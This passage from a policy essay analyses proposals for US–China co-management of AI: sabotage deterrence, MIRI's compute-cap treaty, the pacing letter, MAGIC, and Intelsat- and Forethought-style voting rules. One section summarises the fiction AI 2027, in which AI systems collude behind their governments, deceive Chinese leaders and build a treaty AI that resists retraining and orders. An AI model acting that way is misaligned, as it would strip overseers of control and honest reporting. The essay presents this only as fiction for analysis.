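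Hendrycks and colleagues want similar agreements around MAIM. States would reach formal understandings not to fortify their data centres and would make clear which actions would provoke which response. They could also open their facilities to inspection, so that nobody destroys a data centre that only runs consumer services. These understandings would be a concert. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention "joint off-switches" that states could use together to disable a dangerous project. A shared switch is closer to a condominium, but the label depends on who can press it, which the proposal does not specify. Each power has a veto over the other's project if either can press the switch alone, but if both must agree, the switch gives no protection against a partner that refuses.

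The authors consider whether they are advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities. They answer that they are analysing a situation, as the theorists of nuclear deterrence did, and that shared vulnerability can prevent conflict. This answer is only half convincing, because they also recommend that states expand their arsenals of cyberattacks against AI projects, partly so that nobody has to resort to missiles.

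Timing is a harder problem, because MAIM requires a state to attack first, in peacetime, rather than retaliate after an unmistakable attack as in nuclear deterrence. Leaders may hesitate to do so over a project whose danger is a matter of judgement. The authors recall that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. They also cite Stuxnet, the malicious software aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment. It shows that states do sometimes sabotage a dangerous programme, though the target in that case was a much weaker country.

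As Hendrycks and his co-authors argue, clearer threats and regular inspections would help with this problem. But the more MAIM depends on these measures, the more it needs the negotiations it was supposed to make unnecessary. The authors seem comfortable with that. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and they hope it will end in a slow, internationally supervised effort to build superintelligence and share its benefits, though they don't say who would supervise it.

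### Keeping AI from "rogue actors"

Sabotage can restrain only those who have something to lose, so Hendrycks and his co-authors propose denial for "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and "small pariah states".

The proposals would rely mainly on export controls. Sellers of advanced AI chips would need a licence that identified the chips and the buyer, and the authorities would have to know about every resale or move. Inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. Software in each chip could report its location and shut the chip down if it entered a prohibited country. Governments would also help companies protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. States could agree never to openly release a model with the skills of an expert virologist.

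Each government could do most of this alone. The authors suggest that if Washington guards its AI chips as strictly as uranium, Beijing may do the same for its own safety. This would be parallel restraint. The ban on releasing AI models with a virologist's skills would need an international agreement. The authors base it on the Biological Weapons Convention, which suggests a treaty open to other countries.

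A pariah state, however, is also a third state, and somebody has to decide which countries count as pariahs. If Washington and Beijing drew up the list together and each could block a name, this would be a condominium in the political sense. The paper proposes no procedure for drawing up the list, and the two governments would probably disagree at once. The paper's example of a rogue state's tactics is North Korea, China's treaty ally.

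The plan's export controls also need China's cooperation, even though they would deny China chips. The authors' example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and secretly sends them to China. The authors reply that bitter enemies have worked together on dangerous materials before, and they cite the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to secure Soviet weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. But that programme gave Russia money and assistance, while export controls would restrict China's access to chips.

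### A treaty against superintelligence

Hendrycks and his co-authors reject a voluntary moratorium on AI development. They argue that armies want the very abilities it would forbid, that nobody could verify it, and that states break treaties when no threat of force backs them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have since drafted a moratorium with both inspections and threats of force. Their *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides a full set of articles with a commentary on each. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), combined a moratorium with principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

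Scher and his co-authors would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They limit computing power instead, which they count in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer:

- Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations is forbidden.
- Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations is forbidden.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring.
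- Anything smaller is free.

These limits are so low that between 50 and 100 models had already passed the highest one by mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times that much compute to train. People could keep using such models but not develop them much further.

The second limit, on chips, would give members 120 days to place every linked group more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. The threshold is consistent with the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at half their theoretical speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. They would reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years, so someone with an undeclared group of that size could run small experiments but could hardly train a forbidden model.

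Better algorithms would make this calculation out of date. Scher and his co-authors cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. On that trend, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train now would take 10²² in a little over four years, and the same sixteen chips could train it in a week. So the draft also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. It exempts specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, that don't make AI more capable in general.

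### Two members with a veto

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern a coalition of all member states. It would set policy and the budget, appoint the director-general, and oversee a technical body that coordinates the inspections. The Council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. The director-general could change a training limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

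These powers would extend far into other countries' AI work. A South Korean company, for example, could not begin a training run above 10²² operations unless inspectors representing the United States and China were physically present and approved it in writing. Either country's inspectors could refuse. American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects. The technical body would have to share everything it learned with both governments. The Council could cap the yearly production of AI chips.

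Scher and colleagues leave the Council open to new members and accept that powerful states, such as the other permanent members of the Security Council, will join the agreement only if it suits their interests. Because the Council acts by consensus, both founders would presumably have to approve each new member. A new member would gain a veto in the Council but not the inspectors' right to approve training runs, which the draft gives to the United States and China by name.

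The paper compares its Council to the board of the IAEA, but that board has 35 members, who vote without vetoes. The UN Security Council is a closer match, but its permanent members cannot act without support from other members, whereas under this draft two states could decide everything between themselves.

Other members could request inspections, buy AI chips with a presumption of approval, send a representative to the division that classifies research, and join the Council's discussions when invited, though without a vote. Because they belong to the body and have these rights, the draft is a directorate, though its inner group would be unusually powerful. It is fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect, because the training limits bind the two leaders as much as anyone else, although the leaders have the privilege of administering them.

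The veto would also let China and the United States each block inspections of suspected secret sites on their own territory, because such inspections need the Council's consensus and the article makes no exception for the country under suspicion. If the Council deadlocked, each power would have to rely on its own intelligence services. The inspection mechanism is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

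### Outside the treaty

Under the draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members. The first article requires members to help, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to prevent the development of superintelligence in non-member countries. These measures start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other means of disrupting a project. Members would assume that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

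In their commentary, Scher and his co-authors describe the ability to own and make chips "without a protective response from other states" as an incentive to join. A small country would probably see it as a threat. It could keep its chips by joining, but it would have to accept rules and inspectors that Washington and Beijing controlled. If it stayed out, it would bear the consequences of decisions it had no part in, so the arrangement is a condominium towards non-members.

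Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's AI chips, fits neither group. Under the proposal, it would take on a member's duties without member status by declaring itself bound by the agreement and accepting inspections, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it has not joined.

### Would the treaty be worth it?

Scher and his co-authors admit that neither power was worried enough in 2025 to sign such an agreement, and they suggest building up to it in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency. They list the loss of America's technological lead, which Trump refused to give up in September 2026, among the agreement's drawbacks, but argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should outweigh it. That argument will persuade only readers who find 10 percent plausible.

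*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) objects more specifically that the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a much fuller case for the danger than for a treaty as the best way to avert it, or for enacting the treaty now. Scher and his co-authors start from the book's argument, and the objection is also aimed at a treaty text whose first article is nearly identical to theirs.

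The MIRI draft does more than the book to close this gap, at least on timing. It argues that nobody can tell which training run will produce a dangerous model, and that chips become harder to track as they spread. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which is far more intrusive. The draft argues for a treaty by ruling out other remedies. It says that better defences would arrive too late against some weapons, and that using AI to solve the safety problem would mean trusting the systems whose safety is in doubt. Each point is reasonable, but together they show that the alternatives are risky without showing that the treaty would work.

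The argument about timing has also become a problem for the draft itself. The draft leaves existing models running because, in August 2025, they did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now produces most of the code at the major AI companies. Writing code isn't the same as directing research, but a ban on research by humans would achieve much less if those models could find better algorithms themselves.

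Another objection is that a system for tracking chips and researchers would be very useful to an authoritarian government. Scher and his co-authors accept that states could abuse it, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave the most powerful technology ever made in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. They think narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral controls would reduce the danger. The multilateral controls in their draft are weak, however, because only two governments have a vote and one of them is a one-party state.

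### Calls to pace development

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter about AI that develops better AI. The signatories asked the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the first-day number of signatories, and the programmer and blogger Willison later gave the total as 1,324. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

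The letter's signatories wanted "the option to buy time", a phrase Reece (2026) quotes from the letter. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories did not call for a stop or a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also reads the letter as a request to prepare for a slowdown that governments might need later. He endorses the request and would go somewhat further.

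The signatories appealed to a government because companies have trouble slowing down by themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies might prefer a slower race but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. A rule from Washington could solve this among American companies, but it would leave the same problem between the United States and China, so the effort has to be international.

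Fortune (2026) calls the letter's language careful and slightly vague. This is defensible because the signatories openly say that the world lacks the tools to set a common pace, and nobody can draft a precise limit without a way to measure it. But they also don't say who would decide to slow down, which doesn't depend on technology. Washington has shown that it can act alone. According to Fortune, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. If Washington used this power to buy time for safety work, that would be parallel restraint.

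In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the Indian news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Companies can take the first two steps without any agreement between states, so only the third could involve co-management.

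The calls for pacing leave open details that would determine the kind of co-management. Washington and Beijing would form a concert if they agreed to slow down together, as in the pacing talks that the Center for American Progress proposed, and a condominium if they set a maximum speed for every country. They would also need a way to measure pace. They could use computing power, as in the MIRI draft, the time between releases, or the share of research that AI carries out, and each measure would favour different countries. A cap on computing power would most disadvantage the country with more chips.

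### Threats with and without a joint rule

The table applies the tests to each part of the four proposals.

| Proposal or clause | What it limits | Who can change the limit | Who punishes a breach | Other states | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissinger and Allison: presidential talks | Nothing directly | Each state alone, at home | Nobody | No part in these talks | Prospective concert |
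| Kissinger and Allison: later agency | Not specified | Countries with advanced AI at first, with no voting rule | Not specified | Join later, on unstated terms | Points towards a directorate |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: sabotage | Any project a rival finds intolerable | Each rival alone | The rival | No formal role | No co-management |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: understandings | Fortified data centres | The states that agree | Not specified | Not specified | Prospective concert |
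| Hendrycks and colleagues: chip controls | Chips for "rogue actors" | Each state alone | National authorities | Supplied or denied | Parallel restraint; condominium if the two choose the targets jointly |
| Scher and colleagues: members | Training, chips and research | The Council, where the US and China each have a veto | Other members | Join under rules already made | Directorate |
| Scher and colleagues: non-members | Chips and AI projects | The same Council | Members | Coerced | Condominium |
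| Pacing letter and Amodei's third step | The speed of AI development | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

The MIRI draft and MAIM differ on treaties, but both ultimately rely on threats to disrupt a dangerous project. Under the MIRI draft, a government can read the limit in advance, knows which two states can change it, and can use a procedure for settling disputes before members take action. Under MAIM, a government may find out that it has crossed the limit only when its data centre fails.

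The joint rule makes the draft more predictable but no easier on outsiders. While Washington and Beijing merely deter each other, a third country can hope that one will protect it from the other, but if it stays outside a treaty they run together, it faces both powers.

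## What would a joint US–China AI project share, and who would control it?

Under the arms-control proposals, each country keeps its own AI and accepts limits on it. In a joint project, the two countries would share something, which could be as little as a method for testing models or as much as the only advanced AI in the world. The more they share, the more it matters who can outvote whom, and several of the plans do not specify this.

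### Safety research and tests

American and Chinese researchers already collaborate more than those from any other pair of countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). In AI safety, China has been the United States' main foreign research partner since 2017, although most American papers have no foreign co-author.

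Governments have more to lose from joint work than professors do. Such work might make AI more dangerous everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about other technology, or let a partner plant a hidden flaw. Bucknall and colleagues consider how far each danger applies to four fields of safety research: verification, protocols, infrastructure and testing. They judge verification and protocols easier to share than the other two, based on how each field works and on past cases rather than on measured leaks.

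A verification tool might confirm how much computing power a training run used. Sharing it adds little to anyone's AI, because the tool only checks a claim the developer has already made. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each knew in advance how much the other would see. Still, inspectors in a data centre may learn how its security works, and a partner could build a flaw into the tool that lets it pass the check while cheating. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find the flaws.

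Protocols are safer still to share because they mostly contain what both sides already know. One example is a shared definition of an "AI incident", though none has been published for the incident channel promised in September 2026. The danger is political, since governments and companies often try to write standards that favour themselves.

Testing is harder to share. To learn how much harm a model can do, testers have to draw out its full abilities, and the techniques they use can also improve the model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. A good test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure progress. Testing whether a model could attack a power grid may require knowing where the grid is weak. Rivals could avoid much of this risk by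 starting with tests for false or biased answers.

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Washington gained from safer Soviet weapons, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing much about American ones. The best candidates for sharing in AI are likewise safety measures that benefit the country sharing them and can be explained without revealing much about its own systems.

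Under most of the proposed cooperation, each country would keep control of its own decisions, so it would not be co-management. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties pursue agreed goals separately, from collaboration, in which they work jointly. China would be a full partner from the start in either. But even if the two countries designed a test together, each would decide alone whether to use it and how to respond to the result. MacCarthy and Schonander would go no further than this level of cooperation.

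### A laboratory like CERN

By sharing infrastructure, the two countries would begin to own something together. Research on the largest models needs more computing power than most academics can afford, so Bucknall and colleagues discuss an international computing cluster for safety research. They compare it with CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Researchers could also use the cluster to test verification tools.

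The shared machines would be as useful for building a dangerous model as for studying one, and a partner could tamper with them. But a country that tried to use them to get ahead would be doing so in view of its rival. Bucknall and colleagues propose no decision rule. They also name no members, so China could be a founder but wouldn't have to be.

Each CERN member state has one vote in the governing council, however much it pays, and most decisions need a simple majority. An AI laboratory with the same rule and twelve members, including the United States and China, would operate under an open treaty among equals. The two countries could agree with each other, pay most of the bills and still lose by ten votes to two. They might accept that for basic research, but probably not for anything that affected their security. If they were the only two members, each would have a veto, because a majority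 of two is two, and the project would be a condominium.

Neither the US nor China is a member of CERN, but both belong to ITER, a project to build a fusion reactor in France. Their membership shows that they can share a large scientific project. By 2025, however, ITER was nine years behind schedule, and private fusion companies looked likely to overtake it.

States joined to build ITER because the costs and technical problems were too great for any one of them. That reason is weaker for AI, since American and Chinese companies already train advanced models without each other. The reason applies better to safety research, which earns companies less. Theft is also a bigger risk for a joint AI project than for CERN, because a thief can copy a trained model but can't take a collider.

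### One developer for the whole world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a much larger plan in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that does as well as the most capable people at nearly all intellectual work. Under the plan, only one international institution could develop advanced AI. Its members would forbid everyone else to use more than a set number of operations to train a model. The suggested limit was 10²⁴, the same as in MIRI's later draft treaty.

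MAGIC would first try to build provably safe models about as capable as GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. If it succeeded, it would move slowly to stronger models, and if it failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its computers would not be connected to the internet. Scientists' work would be compartmentalized, and non-compete clauses would keep them out of similar projects after they left. The proposal suggests Singapore as a possible site because it has good relations with both Washington and Beijing.

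Hausenloy and colleagues wrote that the United States and China could champion the project with an initial coalition, so China is a possible founder. They wanted an early, credible promise that every other country could take part and share the benefits. Because wide membership conflicts with security, they proposed broad participation in the ban but limited participation in the most advanced research. Even researchers from member states would receive MAGIC's findings only after it had vetted them.

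The result would be a large body whose members mostly obey the ban and receive the benefits, while a smaller group knows how the technology works. This suggests a directorate. However, the proposal contains no voting rule, so the inner group could be two governments, several, or the scientists themselves. *Taking control* (2023), which also recommends MAGIC, promises "democratic oversight" and says that innovation would go ahead once world leaders and AI experts had judged it safe. Control would depend heavily on which leaders these are and whether any one of them could refuse approval.

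### What Intelsat's votes could do

Intelsat was founded in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites, and it had precise rules for allocating votes. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends it as a template. The United States could have built the system alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, especially in developing countries, and a partnership would look better. It signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

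Members invested in the satellites and used them. Their votes depended on expected use, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. Long-distance domestic calls counted, so calls to Hawaii and Puerto Rico raised the American share. The United States began with 60.1 percent, Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5 percent, and the Europeans had the remaining 31.4 percent.

The United States could therefore pass or block any ordinary decision by itself. Fourteen important matters needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, a little under a third of the votes held by everyone else. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 points, so the Europeans could block these decisions if they stayed together. But on some of the fourteen, including the budget, contracts and launches, the additional requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed within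 sixty days. Europe could delay such a decision for two months but could not stop it if those three allies sided with the United States. In practice, the members settled most things unanimously.

New members could take up to 17 percent of the votes, which would reduce every founder's share proportionally. Forethought puts the guaranteed American minimum at 50.5 percent, but reducing its 60.1 percent share by 17 percent gives 49.9. The difference matters because the United States could still pass an ordinary decision alone with 50.5 percent of the votes but could only block one with 49.9.

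The allies accepted these terms partly because the interim agreements provided for renegotiation. The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent however much the United States used the system, and added an assembly in which each country had one vote. So a dominant power can accept a smaller share later in exchange for speed and control at the start. Forethought thinks Washington might make the same trade over AGI, unless it expects its lead to grow.

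Intelsat is a weaker precedent for dealing with a rival. The United States had kept the founding talks out of the UN, partly for fear that the Soviet Union would prolong them, and the Soviet Union started a competing system in 1971. Intelsat could survive competition, but a project meant to prevent a race to AGI would fail if China ran its own. Forethought suggests that a few founders could have full access to the technology and a wider group could join later with less access. Under that plan, China would presumably join later.

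### The 2026 draft

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) includes a draft treaty with numbers that show who would control what. Its author calls the draft work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

The nine founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to chip production. China is not a founder because the author presumes that Washington would refuse, but it may join later. The proposal excludes Taiwan from the founding group to make Chinese membership easier.

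The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to all countries that keep the rules, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. Votes would be allocated by share, but companies would get none. The United States could therefore make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing the principles it must follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

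The nine founders together hold 67 percent of the shares, just enough to pass a major decision on their own. Blocking one takes a third, and China would fall well short of that even if it bought the entire 23 percent open to later members. Four of the American allies could block a major decision by refusing their consent as founders, however few shares they held.

A gap in the draft could upset this balance. If companies bought all of the last 23 percent, and the count left out their shares because they carry no votes, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5 percent, enough to meet the two-thirds requirement alone. Only the need for the founders' consent would restrain it, and that condition appears in the proposal's summary but not in the treaty text.

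The founders would also have a physical check on the project. Half of its data centres would be in the United States, but leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the centres down. If each could use the switches alone, a founder with 1 or 2 percent of the votes could stop the whole project.

### What a 50–50 split does

None of these plans splits a project equally between the United States and China, which would be the simplest form of condominium. With 50 percent each, neither country would have a majority alone, so even a decision by simple majority would require both to agree.

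A small change in voting shares can change who controls the project, and so can the voting rule. If the shares are 52 and 48 percent, the larger partner decides everything by simple majority, but under a two-thirds rule each partner has a veto. If each partner holds 49 percent and a third member holds 2, any two of the three make a majority, so the smallest member has as much voting power as either of the others. This is one way to bring in an outsider to settle disputes, as Britain and France did on the court of the New Hebrides.

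| Votes | Rule | Who can pass a decision | Who can block one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve equal votes, as in a small CERN | More than half | Any seven states | Any six states |
| Intelsat in 1964: US 60.1% | Ordinary decisions | The US alone | The US alone |
| Intelsat in 1964: US 60.1% | US plus 12.5 points | The US with some European support | The US, or the Europeans together |
| Forethought's 2026 draft: US 52% | More than half | The US alone | The US alone |
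| Forethought's 2026 draft: US 52% | Two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders | The US with enough partners, including five founders | The US, or any four founders |
| US 50%, China 50% | More than half | Only both together | Either |
| US 49%, China 49%, a third member 2% | More than half | Any two | Any two |

A formula based on contributions would probably not give the two countries equal shares, so equal shares would have to be a political choice. Feith, in a text published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, claims that Nvidia's leading AI chips are five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's best. That compares individual chips, not how many each country has. Still, votes based on computing power would favour the United States, as votes based on telephone calls did in 1964. Beijing could reasonably argue for using population or the number of AI researchers instead.

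### An AI that enforces the treaty

The most complete sharing in this literature appears in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in 2025. It follows an American company and its Chinese rival to superintelligence and has two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, diplomats meet in December 2027 and consider merging the two countries' research on the model of CERN or Intelsat, but they do nothing. Neither government wants to be seen giving in, and neither is convinced that technical checks would expose cheating by the other.

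By July 2028 the two countries' AI systems are effectively conducting the negotiations. The Chinese system secretly has goals of its own and offers the American one a deal. They agree to design a new AI, Consensus-1, that will put enforcing a treaty first, even if someone later orders it to do otherwise or tries to retrain it. New chips will run only Consensus-1. The two countries replace their old chips at the same pace, so that neither gains by backing out halfway. They don't need to find every old chip, because once most chips on each side run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war at home.

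Consensus-1 closely resembles a condominium in how it is created. Two sides design it together, either can refuse, and the rest of the world has no part in it. The stronger American side gets most of the resources of space, but a condominium depends on each side having a veto, not on equal shares. Consensus-1 operates differently, though. The British and French Residents went on making decisions for decades, whereas the two governments would control the treaty AI only until they switched it on. After that nobody directs it, and the account of the deal includes no procedure for amending it.

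In one ending of *AI 2027*, the two governments barely control the shared system. The American president is told the full terms of the deal, but the Chinese leaders approve a public version that their own AI wrote to deceive them. A government could safely accept such a system only if it already knew that its AI advisers were loyal, and the Chinese government wrongly trusts its own. In the other ending, the same kind of system enforces a compromise between two disloyal AIs, and humanity does not survive.

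This is fiction, so it is not evidence that anyone could build a reliable treaty AI, and the group behind it has since recommended something else. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out "Plan A", which it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". Its central element, according to *Introducing Plan A*, is a joint regulatory regime, so the two governments would share rules but not a developer. Superintelligence would arrive only in 2040, and Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan to spread power across more companies and countries.

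### Applying the test

| Plan | What the members share | China's place | Who decides | Other states | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucknall and colleagues: verification and protocols | Methods and standards | Partner from the start | Each state alone | Could take part | No co-management |
| Bucknall and colleagues: research cluster | Computers | Possible founder | Not specified | Not specified | Condominium if the two own it alone; otherwise not specified |
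| Hausenloy and colleagues: MAGIC | The only advanced AI developer | Possible founder | Not specified | Can join, with less access to research | Points towards a directorate |
| Forethought: 2026 draft | The only AGI developer | Later entrant | The US alone, or with other founders on major matters | Can join, with smaller votes | Directorate, with China outside the inner group |
| *AI 2027*: Consensus-1 | One AI that enforces a treaty | Co-designer | Both sides at first, then nobody | No role | Condominium in its creation |

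The Forethought draft proposes a directorate that China could join but not help direct, so the United States would be leading a wider body more than managing one jointly with China. MAGIC could be either a directorate or something more equal, depending on its voting rules, which the proposal doesn't specify.

### Secrets, power and delay

A commenter on the forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from spreading out of a multilateral project. This is only an intuition, but the replies are not very reassuring. Hausenloy and colleagues say the Manhattan Project kept its work secret although 130,000 people took part, but Klaus Fuchs, who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. The example therefore supports the case against sharing secrets even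 with an ally. A non-compete clause would also be of little use against a government that wanted its own scientists back.

Forethought proposes a better technical safeguard, if it proves feasible. The project would encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders, and at least two-thirds of the founders would have to act together to unlock them. This would protect the finished model but not what researchers have learned about making it. Forethought's other defence is a small founding group of countries that trust each other. That defence depends on keeping China at a distance, which gives Beijing a reason to continue the race outside the project.

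Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, finds the same dilemma in Plan A. The terms that would attract China, access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington would be least likely to accept. If the deal preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Trump's refusal in September 2026 to "integrate" with a country he considers well behind supports the claim about Washington. Kyle Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese policymakers do not aim for AGI and want to use AI as a tool for other goals. If he is right, an equal share in an AGI project might not be worth much to them.

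Some opponents would reject joint control even if the project leaked nothing. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments because AI will soon be powerful enough to repress people on an unprecedented scale. A shared AGI would give the Chinese government that power. Anthropic sells AI and gains commercially from an American lead, but the worry doesn't depend on that.

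Forethought counts limiting the American government as one of the two main gains from a joint project, along with a monopoly on developing AGI. A project run by one country could make its leaders dictators of the world. The founders' shutdown switches are meant to protect against the United States seizing the data centres after AGI arrives. But Forethought relies on the members being democracies, which it expects to demand checks on one another and to have fewer leaders who want absolute power. The argument is much weaker for a project run by Washington and Beijing. Each could still restrain the other, but neither would have much reason to restrain what the two did together, and everyone else would have given up the right to build an alternative. The network of fewer than ten laboratories that Hausenloy and colleagues suggest would give researchers more independence without changing who governs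 them.

These projects are partly meant to make delay possible. MAGIC is supposed to stop when it cannot prove that a model is safe, and Forethought wants a lead large enough to allow pauses of months at a time. By that standard, deadlock over whether to begin a training run would do no harm, but it could be disastrous when members must decide whether to shut down a dangerous model. To avoid stalemate, Forethought would let the United States make ordinary decisions alone. China would then have to close its own advanced projects and accept the decisions of a body in which it could never win a vote against Washington.

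## What would make two rivals keep such an agreement?

No court or police force could make Washington or Beijing keep an agreement on AI. If one broke it, the other would have to respond itself, and its options would depend on the kind of arrangement they had made.

In a condominium, each partner can block joint decisions or leave, but cannot outvote or fine the other. Its main sanction is therefore to end the arrangement, which is a poor response to a small breach. The members of a concert rely on reciprocity. If one side exceeds a limit, the other can relax its own restraint by a similar amount. A member that cheats also loses standing, so the others become less willing to consult it and respect its interests. Standing matters less between two countries than among five, because the injured party is the only other member.

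The leading states in a directorate can punish ordinary members, by cutting off their chips, for example, but the directorate can hardly punish the leading states themselves. In MIRI's draft agreement, the two founders have a veto over inspections. Whether the leading states obeyed would still depend on what each could do to the others.

### Two vetoes and no tie-breaker

When both countries have a veto, deadlock leaves the existing rule in force, which favours whichever side prefers that rule. Suppose a joint board supervises large training runs, and the United States wants to start one that China opposes. If the rules forbid training without the board's approval, China can block the run by withholding its vote. If they allow training unless the board stops it, the United States can veto any attempt to stop the run.

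A default can also protect a penalty from a veto. After the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions, but any state in the deal could report a serious breach. The sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, but none could veto the sanctions' return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but China and Russia refused to recognise the result. A default rule therefore settles a dispute only if the losing side still accepts the rule when someone applies it.

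An expiry date makes an agreement easier to sign. If a limit lapses after two years unless both countries renew it, neither has to fear being trapped in a bad deal. But the country that needs the deal more may have to make concessions at each renewal.

A neutral arbiter can break a tie, as long as neither party can leave the arbiter's seat empty. The neutral president of the New Hebrides court had no successor after 1939. The United States blocked new appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which lost its quorum in December 2019.

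An arbiter for AI would often have to settle questions of fact, such as whether a data centre had trained a forbidden model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, compare inspectors from the rival country with inspectors from a third party. A country can more easily trust third-party inspectors not to steal its secrets, but a third-party body takes longer to set up and lacks a great power's intelligence services. One compromise is a national inspection office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

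Arms control has precedents for using both national and international inspectors. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors monitored each other's missile plants. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish institute that studies disarmament, contrasts this with the roughly 100 international civil servants who enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention and the International Atomic Energy Agency's approximately 3,000 verification activities a year. It expects an AI treaty to need a combination of these models.

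### When does restraint pay?

A simple model shows when a self-interested country would keep its word. In each of a series of equal periods, the country receives R if both sides show restraint, T if it cheats undetected, and P if the deal has already collapsed, where T > R > P. If the country cheats, its rival discovers this after k periods and abandons the deal for good. The country values a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1.

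Permanent restraint is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which equals R/(1 − δ). Cheating brings T for k periods and P from then on, which is worth [T(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏP]/(1 − δ). Restraint is worth at least as much as cheating if

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator on the right is what the cheater gains per period by cheating, and the denominator is what it loses per period once the rival finds out. The left side shrinks as detection takes longer.

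If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, the right side is 0.5. Since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ about 0.48, restraint is worth more than cheating only if the rival discovers the cheating within six periods. Restraint is worth 30 in total, compared with 28.7 for cheating discovered after six periods and 30.9 for cheating discovered after seven. These numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real payoffs, and a period could be a month or a year.

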